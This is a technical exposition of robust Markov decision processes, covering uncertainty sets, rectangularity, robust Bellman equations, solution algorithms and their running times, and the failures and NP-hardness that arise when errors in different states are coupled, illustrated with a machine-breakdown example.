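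The KL ball gives the better figure partly because it rests on a large-sample approximation, whereas the L1 formula holds for any number of observations. With 10 steps and one breakdown, the approximation puts the upper limit at 0.33, well below the 0.445 from the standard interval quoted earlier. But the L1 formula can be too conservative to be of much use. Petrik and Russell consider a state from which the process moved to three next states 3, 2 and 5 times. At 90 per cent confidence, the formula gives a radius of 1.05 (with $m=3$), so the adversary may move more than half of the probability. Doubling the number of states also roughly doubles the observations needed for each state-action pair and doubles the number of pairs, so the total data required roughly quadruples.

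### Separate regions or one joint region

Real problems have many uncertain distributions, and the guarantee holds only if all of them are right at once. Suppose the temperature around the machine takes one of twenty equally likely values at each step, and fast running has a different unknown breakdown probability at each temperature. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that an engineer tests fast running for 100 steps at each temperature and sees 10 breakdowns every time.

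A likelihood region keeps the parameter values that explain the data nearly as well as the best-fitting ones do. The engineer could build a 95 per cent region for each temperature, but the chance that all twenty contain the truth is only $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent. The usual correction divides the permitted error among the regions, so each must hold with a confidence of 99.75 per cent. The alternative is one joint region with a single limit on the total lack of fit. Writing $p_i$ for the breakdown probability at temperature $i$, the limit is

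$$\sum_{i=1}^{20}100\Big[0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{p_i}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1-p_i}\Big]\le 15.7,$$

where 15.7 is half the 95 per cent quantile of a chi-square variable with 20 degrees of freedom.

| Region | Approximate chance that it contains the truth | Highest breakdown probability at one temperature | Highest if all temperatures are equally bad | Robust return of always running fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
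| Separate, uncorrected | 36% | 0.169 | 0.169 | 44.9 |
| Separate, corrected | 95% | 0.214 | 0.214 | 42.0 |
| Joint | 95% | 0.340 | 0.142 | 46.7 |

The joint region allows a bigger error at any single temperature, but only if the estimates for the other temperatures are almost exactly right. The value of always running fast depends on the average breakdown probability, and twenty independent estimates are unlikely all to be badly wrong in the same direction, so the joint region guarantees a higher value than the corrected separate regions. Its guarantee is even higher than that of the uncorrected regions, which don't deliver the promised confidence. But if the machine stayed at one temperature throughout, the joint region would guarantee only 35.7, against 42.0 for the corrected separate regions.

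The joint region also couples the states because it limits their combined error, so a larger error in one state leaves less room for error in the others. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, use such regions as a leading example of coupled uncertainty that arises from ordinary statistics even when the states have no physical link.

Petrik and Russell argue that confidence regions of any kind are larger than they need to be. A region that contains the true kernel makes the floor valid for every policy at once, but the planner needs a valid floor only for the policy that the agent will use. Let $v$ be that policy's value function in the robust problem and $p^*$ the true next-state distribution. It is enough that, in every state and for the action the policy takes there,

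$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p^*(s')v(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ is the set of distributions allowed for that state and action. The set can satisfy this without containing $p^*$. For the machine at a single temperature, only underestimating the breakdown probability does harm, so a one-sided limit of 0.156 can replace the 0.169 from the two-sided region. In larger problems the value function depends on the set and the best set depends on the value function, so Petrik and Russell's algorithm alternates between solving the robust problem and reshaping the set until the floor is valid for the policy it has found.

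### Choosing the radius

A larger set extends the guarantee to more environments, but it can also lead the planner to a policy with a lower return in the nominal model. In the original machine problem, the nominal return drops in a single step. As long as the highest breakdown probability in the set is below 0.25, the robust policy is to run fast, just as in the nominal model, so the nominal return stays at 50. Above 0.25, the planner switches to running slowly, and the nominal return falls to 40. Enlarging the set further does not lower it again, because the return from running slowly does not depend on the breakdown probability.

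More states allow more such switches. Iyengar measured their combined effect on randomly generated stopping problems, in which an agent watches a process with 100 or 200 states and decides when to stop and collect a reward. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policies earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary policy in the nominal model, but their worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high as the ordinary policy's. Iyengar suggests that the loss was so small relative to the gain because the two policies differed in only a few critical states. The results come from three simulation runs, which Iyengar calls preliminary, and the ratio is weak evidence about problems where dangerous states are common.

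*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes the same choice for one-off decisions as a balance between miscoverage, when the outcome falls outside the set, and regret, the loss compared with a decision made knowing the outcome. For sequential problems, *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves that, with a fixed amount of data, a smaller radius gives a tighter bound on how far the robust policy falls short of the best one, but the bound holds with less confidence. A planner who can collect more data can choose the sample size and the radius together to meet any target for the bound's tightness and confidence.

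These results concern estimation error. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* notes that the radius should depend on whether the uncertainty comes from estimation error or from misspecification at deployment. A million simulated steps shrink the ball almost to a point, but that point is the simulator's kernel rather than the real system's. An engineer therefore has to base the radius on measurements of the real system or on judgement.

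The mixture sets in the same paper need no chosen radius, because the differences among the listed kernels determine the set's width. That is convenient when the kernels represent real alternatives. But if they all share the same mistake, their close agreement makes the set small and the worst-case return misleadingly high.

### From Satia and Lave to the 2005 formulations

Satia and Lave proposed planning with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. They set a lower and an upper limit on each probability and, as Ou and Bi recount, used an algorithm that improved the policy step by step using linear programming. White and Eldeib later studied similar sets defined by linear constraints. In 2000 Givan and colleagues introduced bounded-parameter MDPs, which put intervals on the rewards as well as the probabilities. Because these problems have a special ordering structure, their method could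 bound the optimal values without a computationally demanding optimisation.

Iyengar criticized the work of Satia and Lave, White and Eldeib, and Bagnell and colleagues (2001) for not explaining where the limits on the probabilities should come from, and for requiring at least ten times as much computation to solve the robust problem as the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui, working independently, addressed both points by using statistical confidence regions that permit fast computation. Their paper and the journal version of Iyengar's report both appeared in 2005 and became the basis of modern robust MDPs.

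Iyengar also identified that the fast computation depends on an assumption called rectangularity, which says that the adversary's choice for one state and action must not limit its later choices. Under this assumption, a robust version of the Bellman equation holds. Iyengar warned in the same report that the assumption is not always appropriate.

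## How rectangularity makes robust planning tractable

Rectangularity is a condition on the shape of the uncertainty set that lets a planner run a small, separate worst-case search in each state instead of searching over entire kernels for the worst one. Standard methods for solving MDPs then work almost unchanged.

### Sets that are products

A rectangle in the plane contains every point whose first coordinate lies in one interval and whose second lies in another, so any allowed first coordinate can go with any allowed second one. A rectangular uncertainty set has the same property, with parts of the transition kernel in place of coordinates. The 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui used the finest division. Each state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ of possible next-state distributions, and the uncertainty set is the Cartesian product of them all:

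$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

Such a set is sa-rectangular. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem worked out the theory of a coarser division in 2013, following a 2007 thesis by Le Tallec. An s-rectangular set is a product over states only,

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s},$$

where each member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ specifies the next-state distributions for all the actions in state $s$ together. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but the reverse is false.

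Suppose the machine from earlier has two fast settings, A and B. Both earn 12 per step, but they break the machine with unknown probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. If each probability can take any value from 0 to 0.4 regardless of the other, the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. If an inspection shows that they add up to 0.4, a high value for one setting forces a low value for the other, so the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular.

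A set can also be neither, as when the machine again has only the fast setting and the factory fitted one of two bearings. With the light bearing, the machine breaks with probability 0.4 per step and each repair attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. With the heavy bearing, both probabilities are 0.1. Breakdowns happen in the working state and repairs in the broken one, so the choice of bearing couples the two states. Grand-Clément shows that a set is s-rectangular if and only if taking some states' rows from one kernel in the set and the other states' rows from another always produces a kernel in the set. This set fails the test because combining the light bearing's breakdown probability with the heavy bearing's repair probability produces a kernel outside it.

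Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain the two kinds of rectangularity by what the adversary can see. With an sa-rectangular set, it is as if the adversary picked the next-state distribution after seeing the agent's action. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary must commit before the agent draws an action, as in the earlier coin-toss example. They argue that letting the adversary see the action gives it too much power and often makes policies overly conservative. An L1 ball around each row gives an sa-rectangular set. To get an s-rectangular one, the planner can make all the actions in a state share a single budget:

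$$\sum_a\sum_{s'}\lvert P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\rvert\le d_s.$$

### Splitting the adversary's problem by state

To evaluate a stationary policy $\pi$, take a kernel $P$ from the set and a guess $v$ at the values, and define the one-step backup

$$(T^{P}v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

The policy's true value function under $P$, written $v^P$, is the only $v$ that this backup leaves unchanged. The robust backup takes the lowest result in each state:

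$$(Tv)(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\,(T^{P}v)(s).$$

Let $\bar v$ be the fixed point of the robust backup $T$, which exists and is unique, as shown below. For every kernel $P$ in the set, the policy's value function $v^P$ is at least $\bar v$ in every state. Applying $T^P$ once gives $T^P\bar v\ge T\bar v=\bar v$. Since $T^P$ is monotone, applying it repeatedly never lowers the values, and they converge to $v^P$. So far the argument works for an uncertainty set of any shape.

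Rectangularity makes the bound exact. The backup in state $s$ uses only the kernel's rows for that state, so each state's minimum comes with its own worst rows. A product set contains the kernel that joins all these rows together. Under that kernel, the ordinary backup leaves $\bar v$ unchanged, so $\bar v$ is the policy's value function there. The global minimum has therefore split into one minimum per state:

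$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}v^{P}(s)=\bar v(s)\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

This last step fails for the two bearings. Taking the minimum in each state separately combines the light bearing's breakdown probability with the heavy bearing's repair probability, which puts the value of always running fast at 28. The worst real machine has the light bearing and returns 39.1. Grand-Clément also proves that rectangularity is, in a sense, the weakest assumption that rules out such failures.

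We can also see this result by treating the adversary as the agent in its own MDP. Its actions in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its rewards are the original rewards negated. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so a single kernel is worst for $\pi$ wherever the process starts. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (Wang, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proves that only the extreme points, or corners, of the set matter for robust values. An L1 ball has finitely many corners, so a finite list of kernels can replace the infinite set.

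### The robust Bellman equation and its algorithms

To find the best policy, the planner adds a maximum over what the agent does in each state. For an sa-rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation is

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

For an s-rectangular set, the agent chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over actions, and the adversary replies with distributions for all the actions at once:

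$$v(s)=\max_{\mu}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a\mu(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

A backup for one state and action might involve three possible next states, worth 10, 2 and 0 in immediate reward plus discounted later value. If their nominal probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected value is 7.4. When the uncertainty set is a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expected value falls to 6.4. With a larger radius, the adversary takes all the probability from the best state before taking any from the next best. At radius 0.8, it takes 0.7 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, which lowers the expected value to 0.2. Most of the computation is sorting the next states by value.

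The right-hand side of either equation is a contraction, so it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $g$ in every state. For a fixed action and a fixed kernel, their backups differ by at most $\gamma g$, because averaging cannot enlarge the difference and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$. The same bound holds after taking a minimum. If the adversary uses the distribution that is worst for $w$ against $v$, the result is at most $\gamma g$ above the minimum for $w$, and the minimum for $v$ is no higher than that. Swapping $v$ and $w$ gives the bound in the other direction, and the same reasoning covers the maximum. Each equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated backups approach it from any starting guess. Grand-Clément points out that this argument never uses rectangularity. Without rectangularity, the equation still has a solution,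 but that solution need not be the robust value of any policy.

Robust value iteration consists of these repeated backups. For the machine with one fast setting, a repair probability of 0.25 and a breakdown probability anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the estimates of the working state's value start at zero and then run 12, 17.6, 22.08 and so on, approaching 40. Fast running looks best on the first pass, when both states are still valued at zero. From the second pass on, the adversary sets the breakdown probability to 0.5 and slow running is better.

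Each pass shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$, as in an ordinary MDP, so robustness does not raise the number of passes needed to guarantee a given accuracy. By Grand-Clément's bound, if $\gamma=0.99$ and the first pass changes no value by more than 1, 922 passes are enough to bring every value within 0.01 of the solution. The policy that is best under those approximate values may still fall short of the optimum by up to 1.98, on a scale where returns can reach 100, so a planner who wants a near-optimal policy has to run more passes.

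Robust policy iteration alternates between computing the robust values of the current policy and choosing, in each state, the action or mixture of actions that does best against the adversary at those values. Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. According to Ho and colleagues, the method tends to be faster in practice than value iteration when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but each round requires solving a large linear program, which restricts it to small problems.

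Cutting the evaluation step short saves time but can prevent convergence. Ho and colleagues report doubts about the convergence guarantees of early attempts, including Satia and Lave's, and note that several natural variants loop forever on some inputs. A loop can easily arise if the agent responds only to the adversary's last move. For example, suppose the breakdown probabilities of settings A and B add up to 0.4. The agent runs A, the adversary puts the whole 0.4 on A, the agent switches to B, the adversary moves the 0.4 to B, and the cycle repeats. Partial policy iteration, which Ho and colleagues propose, evaluates each policy only approximately but still converges at rate $\gamma$ for both kinds of rectangular set. In their experiments it was several orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration.

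### When the best policy has to randomise

With an sa-rectangular set, each action has a worst-case value that does not depend on how often the agent takes that action. A mixture of actions has an average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest. The agent can therefore always take the action with the largest value, so a deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

With an s-rectangular set, harming one action can limit how much the adversary can harm another, and the agent can exploit this by randomising. In the example with settings A and B, with $p_A+p_B=0.4$ and a repair probability of 0.25, if the agent always runs A, the adversary sets $p_A=0.4$ and the return from the working state is 33.3. Always running B gives the same return, and running slowly gives 40. But if the agent tosses a fair coin at each step to choose A or B, the average breakdown probability is 0.2 whatever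 the adversary does, and the return is 42.9.

Grand-Clément proves that the agent never needs to mix more than $\dim(\mathcal{P}_s) + 1$ actions in a state $s$, where $\dim(\mathcal{P}_s)$ is the number of independent ways the adversary's choice there can vary. In the example only $p_A$ can vary freely, so two actions are enough. The optimal probabilities can be irrational, however. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the only optimal policy takes one of the actions with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73.

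If an s-rectangular set is compact (bounded and including its boundary) and convex (containing every average of its members), it makes no difference whether the planner or the adversary moves first:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P)=\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P).$$

Under rectangularity, strong duality can be proved by applying a minimax theorem in each state separately. The usual minimax theorems don't apply directly to the full problem because the return need not be concave in the policy or convex in the kernel. A single backup, however, is linear in the agent's probabilities and linear in the adversary's. At the solution $v^*$ of the robust Bellman equation, the theorem therefore gives a mixture of actions and a set of rows that are best replies to each other. Joining these across states gives a policy $\pi^*$ and a kernel $P^*$. No kernel in the set gives $\pi^*$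 values below $v^*$, and no policy achieves values above $v^*$ against $P^*$, even by using the history, because the problem is an ordinary MDP once the kernel is fixed. The stationary policy $\pi^*$ is therefore optimal among all policies from every starting state.

Knowing $P^*$ is not enough to find the robust policy. In the example, $P^*$ gives both settings a breakdown probability of 0.2, which makes them equally good. Always running A is therefore optimal under $P^*$, but its robust return is only 33.3.

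The example also shows that without convexity, a policy with memory can guarantee more than any stationary policy. Suppose the planner knows that one setting never breaks the machine and that the other breaks it with probability 0.4, but not which is which. The set now contains two kernels and is still s-rectangular, but it is no longer convex. Tossing a coin at every step still returns 42.9, the most that any stationary policy can guarantee. A policy with memory can instead toss the coin once, keep the chosen setting until the machine first breaks, and then use the other setting permanently. This returns 60 if the chosen setting is the safe one and 41.5 if it is not, or 50.8 on average under either kernel. Making the set convex adds the kernel in which both settings break the machine with probability 0.2. Under that kernel, a breakdown gives no information about which setting is better,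 so remembering it does not help.

Strong duality holds for compact sa-rectangular sets even when they are not convex. At $v^*$, the adversary can choose the worst distribution for each state-action pair separately. These distributions remain the worst whatever the agent does, so the adversary loses nothing by moving first. Evaluating a fixed policy does not require convexity for sa-rectangular or s-rectangular sets, because the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP, where it gains nothing by averaging its options.

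### Robustness as a penalty

When the uncertainty set is a norm ball around the nominal kernel $\hat P$, a short formula can replace the inner minimisation. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, state it for both kinds of rectangular set. If the reward is known and depends only on the current state and action, the robust backup of a policy $\pi$ is

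$$(Tv)(s)=(T^{\hat P}v)(s)-\gamma\,\sigma(v)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,d_{sa}\qquad\text{(sa-rectangular)},$$

$$(Tv)(s)=(T^{\hat P}v)(s)-\gamma\,\sigma(v)\,d_s\,\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert\qquad\text{(s-rectangular)}.$$

Here $d_{sa}$ and $d_s$ are the radii of the balls, and $\sigma(v)$ measures how much values vary across states. For an L1 ball, $\sigma(v)$ is half the gap between the highest and lowest values, and $\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert$ is the probability of the agent's most likely action. For an L2 ball, $\sigma(v)$ is the square root of the sum of the values' squared deviations from their mean, and $\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation, so robust planning over these balls is equivalent to solving a regularised MDP.

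In the earlier backup, a total variation radius of 0.1 is an L1 radius of 0.2. The discounted values of the next states range from 0 to 10, and half that range is 5, so the penalty is $0.2\times5=1$ and the backup falls from 7.4 to 6.4, as before.

Under the s-rectangular formula, mixing actions can raise the worst-case value. Suppose a second action leads to the same three next states with probabilities 0.68, 0.2 and 0.12, so its nominal value is 7.2, and the two actions share the L1 radius of 0.2. An agent that always takes the better action has a worst-case value of $7.4-1=6.4$. One that takes each action half the time gets $7.3-0.5=6.8$, because the penalty is multiplied by the probability of its most likely action, which is one half.

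The formula is exact only if the adversary can make its preferred change without making any probability negative. At a total variation radius of 0.8, it gives $7.4-8=-0.6$, but the true worst case is 0.2, and no next state is worth less than 0. The formula can also be far too low at small radii, because $\sigma(v)$ covers all states, including those that the action never reaches. If one such state is worth 100, the formula gives $7.4-0.2\times50=-2.6$, but the true worst case is still 6.4, because the adversary has no probability to remove from that state. The formula still gives a valid lower bound, but the bound can be too low to be useful. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the enlarged set may contain absurd models and lead to needlessly conservative policies, but consider it appropriate for agents that learn without a model.

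The formula speeds up a robust policy gradient method, which improves a policy in small steps. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and accuracy $\epsilon$, one step takes on the order of $S^2A\log(1/\epsilon)$ operations, the same as without robustness, whereas general convex optimisation over an s-rectangular set takes $S^4A^3\log(1/\epsilon)$. The method is fast partly because the worst kernel has a simple form. With an L1 ball, for example, the adversary moves probability from the same best state to the same worst state in every row of the kernel.

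### How long the computation takes

A planner who wants the exact worst case over valid probabilities has to solve the inner problem in every state on every pass. For s-rectangular sets, Wiesemann and colleagues solved these problems with commercial optimisation software, which is practical only for small MDPs. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) instead uses bisection to find each state's value. For each guess at the value, the algorithm computes, separately for each action, the smallest change to the nominal distribution that brings the action's expected value down to the guess. If these changes together fit within the state's budget, the true value is no higher than the guess, and otherwise it is higher, so each guess halves the remaining range.

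The two actions above have nominal values of 7.4 and 7.2 and share a total variation budget of 0.1. The adversary lowers an action's value by 0.1 for each 0.01 of probability it moves. Lowering both values to 7 requires moving $0.04+0.02=0.06$, which is within the budget. Lowering them to 6.5 requires $0.09+0.07=0.16$, which exceeds it. The search returns 6.8, which uses exactly the whole budget and agrees with the penalty formula.

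One pass of ordinary value iteration takes on the order of $AS^2$ operations. Apart from factors that depend on the accuracy, the new method multiplies this by $\log S$ for L1 balls, $\log A$ for KL balls and $S$ for L2 balls. Ho and colleagues timed complete runs of robust value iteration with a discount factor of 0.99 on a single processor thread, comparing bisection with three commercial solvers and their own earlier homotopy method. The homotopy method handles L1 balls by tracing how the worst distribution changes as the radius grows from zero. The table gives times in seconds for L1 balls. The first three problems are randomly generated, and the last two are standard reinforcement learning test problems.

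| Problem | Bisection | Homotopy | Fastest commercial solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 states, 10 actions | 0.32 | 0.11 | 8.76 |
| 50 states, 50 actions | 14.8 | 131 | 1,198 |
| 100 states, 100 actions | 104 | 4,241 | 16,941 |
| Blackjack | 77.8 | 30.4 | 1,062 |
| Taxi | 560 | 31.2 | 7,870 |

Bisection solved the largest random problem in less than two minutes, while the best commercial solver took nearly five hours. On the same problem, bisection took 547 seconds with KL balls and 590 with L2 balls. But the homotopy method was faster than bisection on all 15 standard test problems, and 18 times as fast on Taxi. This may be because each action in the random problems can lead to 30 per cent of all states, while actions in most of the test problems lead to only a few. These problems are also small by the standards of robotics. Taxi has 500 states, far fewer than a simulator with a million.

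All these algorithms approximate the robust value to a chosen accuracy. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) study how hard it is to decide exactly whether any policy has a robust return above a given threshold, for sets defined by linear inequalities. For sa-rectangular sets the problem is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed policy in polynomial time. Robust policy iteration runs in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time. Whether that is possible was a long-standing open question when Suilen and Pérez wrote. For s-rectangular sets, where the best policy may have to randomise, they prove only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough, so the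 running time could still grow exponentially.

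## What breaks when errors in different states are coupled

When an uncertainty set couples states, the solution of the robust Bellman equation can lie below the true robust return. For every compact convex set that couples states, the equation gives the wrong answer for some rewards. The best policy may depend on where the agent is likely to start and on what it has observed so far. Even computing the robust return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

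### Worst cases that no single kernel combines

Because the robust backup takes its minimum in each state separately, it ignores which rows can occur together. The recursion therefore gives the same answer for a coupled set $\mathcal{P}$ as for its s-rectangular extension,

$$\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal{P})=\prod_s\mathcal{P}_s,\qquad \mathcal{P}_s=\{P(\cdot\mid s,\cdot):P\in\mathcal{P}\},$$

which is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$. The recursion still gives a lower bound on a policy's robust return, but the extra kernels in the extension can make that bound too low.

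The machine from the earlier example has either a light bearing (breakdown probability 0.4, repair probability 0.5) or a heavy one (both probabilities 0.1). The table gives the return from always running fast.

| Kernel | Starting in the working state | Starting in the broken state | Either start equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bearing | 39.1 | 26.1 | 32.6 |
| Heavy bearing | 46.7 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
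| Breakdown 0.4, repair 0.1 (only in the extension) | 28.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

The light bearing is worse for a machine that starts in working order, because it soon breaks, while the heavy bearing is worse for one that starts broken, because repairs take so long. No bearing is worst from both starts, so the policy has no single worst-case value function. If both starts are equally likely, the average of the two separate worst cases, 39.1 and 13.3, is 26.2. The robust return is higher, at 30.0, because the adversary has to fit one bearing before the starting state is drawn. For this reason, Grand-Clément defines optimality in robust problems by the return instead of comparing values state by state.

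The recursion's answer of 28 is correct if the adversary may pick a new kernel from the set at every step, after seeing the current state. Grand-Clément proves that a stationary policy's worst return is then exactly its robust return over the s-rectangular extension. In the machine example, this means that someone fits the light bearing whenever the machine is working and the heavy one whenever it is broken. If the factory fitted one bearing permanently, 28 is too low.

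### A best action that depends on the start

An ordinary MDP, or a robust one with a compact convex s-rectangular uncertainty set, has a uniformly optimal policy, one that is optimal for every distribution of starting states. An example from Grand-Clément shows that coupling can rule this out. The agent starts in state $s_0$ or $s_1$, and the discount factor is zero, so only the first reward counts. A single unknown number $p \in [0, 1]$ governs the transitions out of both states.

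In $s_0$, action $a_1$ earns 1 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise nothing, while action $a_2$ always loses 1. In $s_1$, action $a_1$ earns nothing, while action $a_2$ wins 1 with probability $p$ and loses 1 with probability $1-p$. The expected rewards are:

| State | Action $a_1$ | Action $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $1-p$ | $-1$ |
| $s_1$ | $0$ | $2p-1$ |

An agent that knows it will start in $s_0$ should take $a_1$. The adversary then sets $p=1$, and the return is 0. An agent that knows it will start in $s_1$ should also take $a_1$, because if it took $a_2$, the adversary would set $p=0$ and the agent would lose 1.

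Now suppose both starts are equally likely. The agent still takes $a_1$ in $s_0$, and in $s_1$ it takes $a_1$ with probability $y$. Its return is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-p)+(1-y)(2p-1)\big],$$

which is $y/2$ when $p=0$ and $(1-y)/2$ when $p=1$. The return is linear in $p$, so one of these is the worst case. The best choice is $y=\tfrac12$, which guarantees $\tfrac14$. Always taking $a_1$ guarantees only 0.

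The gamble in $s_1$ does badly when $p$ is low, but that is when the return in $s_0$ is high. An agent that might have started in either state can accept some risk in $s_1$, because gains in $s_0$ offset the losses there. An agent that is certain to start in $s_1$ has no such offset, and the policy with $y=\tfrac12$ guarantees it only $-\tfrac12$. No policy is best in both situations, and remembering the past does not help, since only the first action counts. The recursion does not account for the offset, so it gives both states a value of 0 and the even start a return of 0.

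Grand-Clément also proves that some policy is always optimal from each known starting state, because the agent can observe its starting state and follow the best policy for it. In the example, that policy is to take $a_1$ everywhere. The problem arises only when the start is random and the agent must commit to a policy beforehand. An agent that planned for the even start and then started in $s_1$ would do better to switch from $y=\tfrac12$ to $y=1$. Decision theorists call this time inconsistency, and Ou and Bi note that the literature on risk measures defines rectangularity in a way that connects it with time consistency.

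### Memory helps even when the set is convex

With an s-rectangular set, a policy with memory can beat every stationary policy only if the set is not convex. When errors in different states are coupled, this can happen even if the set is convex. In another example from Grand-Clément, the process has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and starts in $s_0$. At every step, the next state is $s_0$ with probability $p$ and $s_1$ with probability $1-p$, whatever the current state and action. The adversary chooses $p$ once, anywhere from 0 to 1, so the set is convex.

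The agent in effect bets on the next move. Betting that the process will stay where it is earns 0 if it stays and $-1$ if it moves. Betting that it will move earns 1 if it moves and $-1$ if it stays. If the agent bets on staying with probability $x$ whenever it is in $s_0$, its expected reward there is

$$x(p-1)+(1-x)(1-2p).$$

With $x=\tfrac23$ this is $-\tfrac13$ for every $p$, and the same mixture has the same effect in $s_1$. The return is therefore

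$$-\frac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}.$$

No stationary policy guarantees more. If $x$ is below $\tfrac23$, the adversary sets $p=1$, so the process never leaves $s_0$ and the agent earns $x-1$ per step, which is less than $-\tfrac13$. If $x$ is above $\tfrac23$, the adversary sets $p=\tfrac13$. The expected reward in $s_0$ then falls below $-\tfrac13$, while in $s_1$ it is $-\tfrac13$ whatever the agent does.

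A policy with memory can do better by using one observation. It plays the same mixture for the first two steps and notes where the first move led. From the third step on, it always bets that the process will land in that state again. If the first move led to $s_0$, which has probability $p$, each later step earns $-(1-p)^2$ on average. If the move led to $s_1$, each later step earns $-p^2$. The overall average is

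$$-p(1-p)^2-(1-p)p^2=-p(1-p),$$

which is never below $-\tfrac14$. The policy therefore guarantees

$$-\frac13-\frac{\gamma}{3}-\frac{\gamma^2}{4(1-\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ this is $-2.66$, compared with $-3.33$ for the best stationary policy. A policy that kept gathering evidence about $p$ might do even better, but that belongs in the later discussion of learning during deployment.

The observation is valuable because the same $p$ applies in both states. If $p$ could differ between them, the adversary would set it to $\tfrac23$ in $s_0$ and $\tfrac13$ in $s_1$. The process would then stay in its current state with probability $\tfrac23$, both bets would earn $-\tfrac13$ on average, and nothing the agent observed could improve its choices. This kernel belongs to the rectangular extension but not to the coupled set. Under it, every policy has a return of $-3.33$, which is also the value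 the recursion gives.

A policy that depends on the whole history is hard to store and to explain. Grand-Clément points out that an agent willing to give up a little return can stop using its memory after a while and follow any stationary policy from then on, because discounting makes the later rewards negligible. In the betting example with $\gamma=0.9$, using memory for 73 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of the best guarantee. This helps only a little, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

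### Why evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also give one for every problem in NP. Computer scientists widely regard NP-hard problems as intractable in general. One can prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it, which is called a reduction.

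Ou and Bi credit Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) with the first proofs that robust MDPs without rectangularity are NP-hard. Wiesemann and colleagues' reduction starts from 0/1 integer programming, the problem of deciding whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution in zeros and ones. Ou and Bi sketch their own reduction from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes every clause of a logical formula true. Each clause becomes a state, and the transition probabilities encode the variables. A variable must have the same truth value in every clause where it appears, which couples the states. If each clause could set its variables separately, as in a rectangular problem, solving the clauses one at a time would be easy.

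Grand-Clément gives a complete proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Given $n$ points and a set of one-way links between them, the problem is to decide whether a route along the links visits every point exactly once and returns to its starting point.

To translate this into robust policy evaluation, let each point be a state. There is only one action, so the policy has nothing to decide. The process starts at a point $s_0$ and earns 1 whenever it is there, including at the start, and nothing anywhere else. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that moves only along links and satisfies

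$$\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s)=1\quad\text{for every state }s'.$$

Each row of a kernel sums to one by definition. Requiring each column to sum to one as well couples the states, because a higher probability of moving to $s'$ from one state leaves less for the others. All the conditions are linear, so the set of allowed kernels is convex and easy to write down.

The adversary wants to keep the process away from $s_0$ for as long as possible. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the process first returns to $s_0$. Each return starts the process afresh, so the return $R$ satisfies $R=1+\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]R$, and therefore

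$$R=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]}.$$

If a Hamiltonian cycle exists, the adversary can choose the kernel that follows it. The process then comes back to $s_0$ every $n$ steps, and $R=1/(1-\gamma^n)$.

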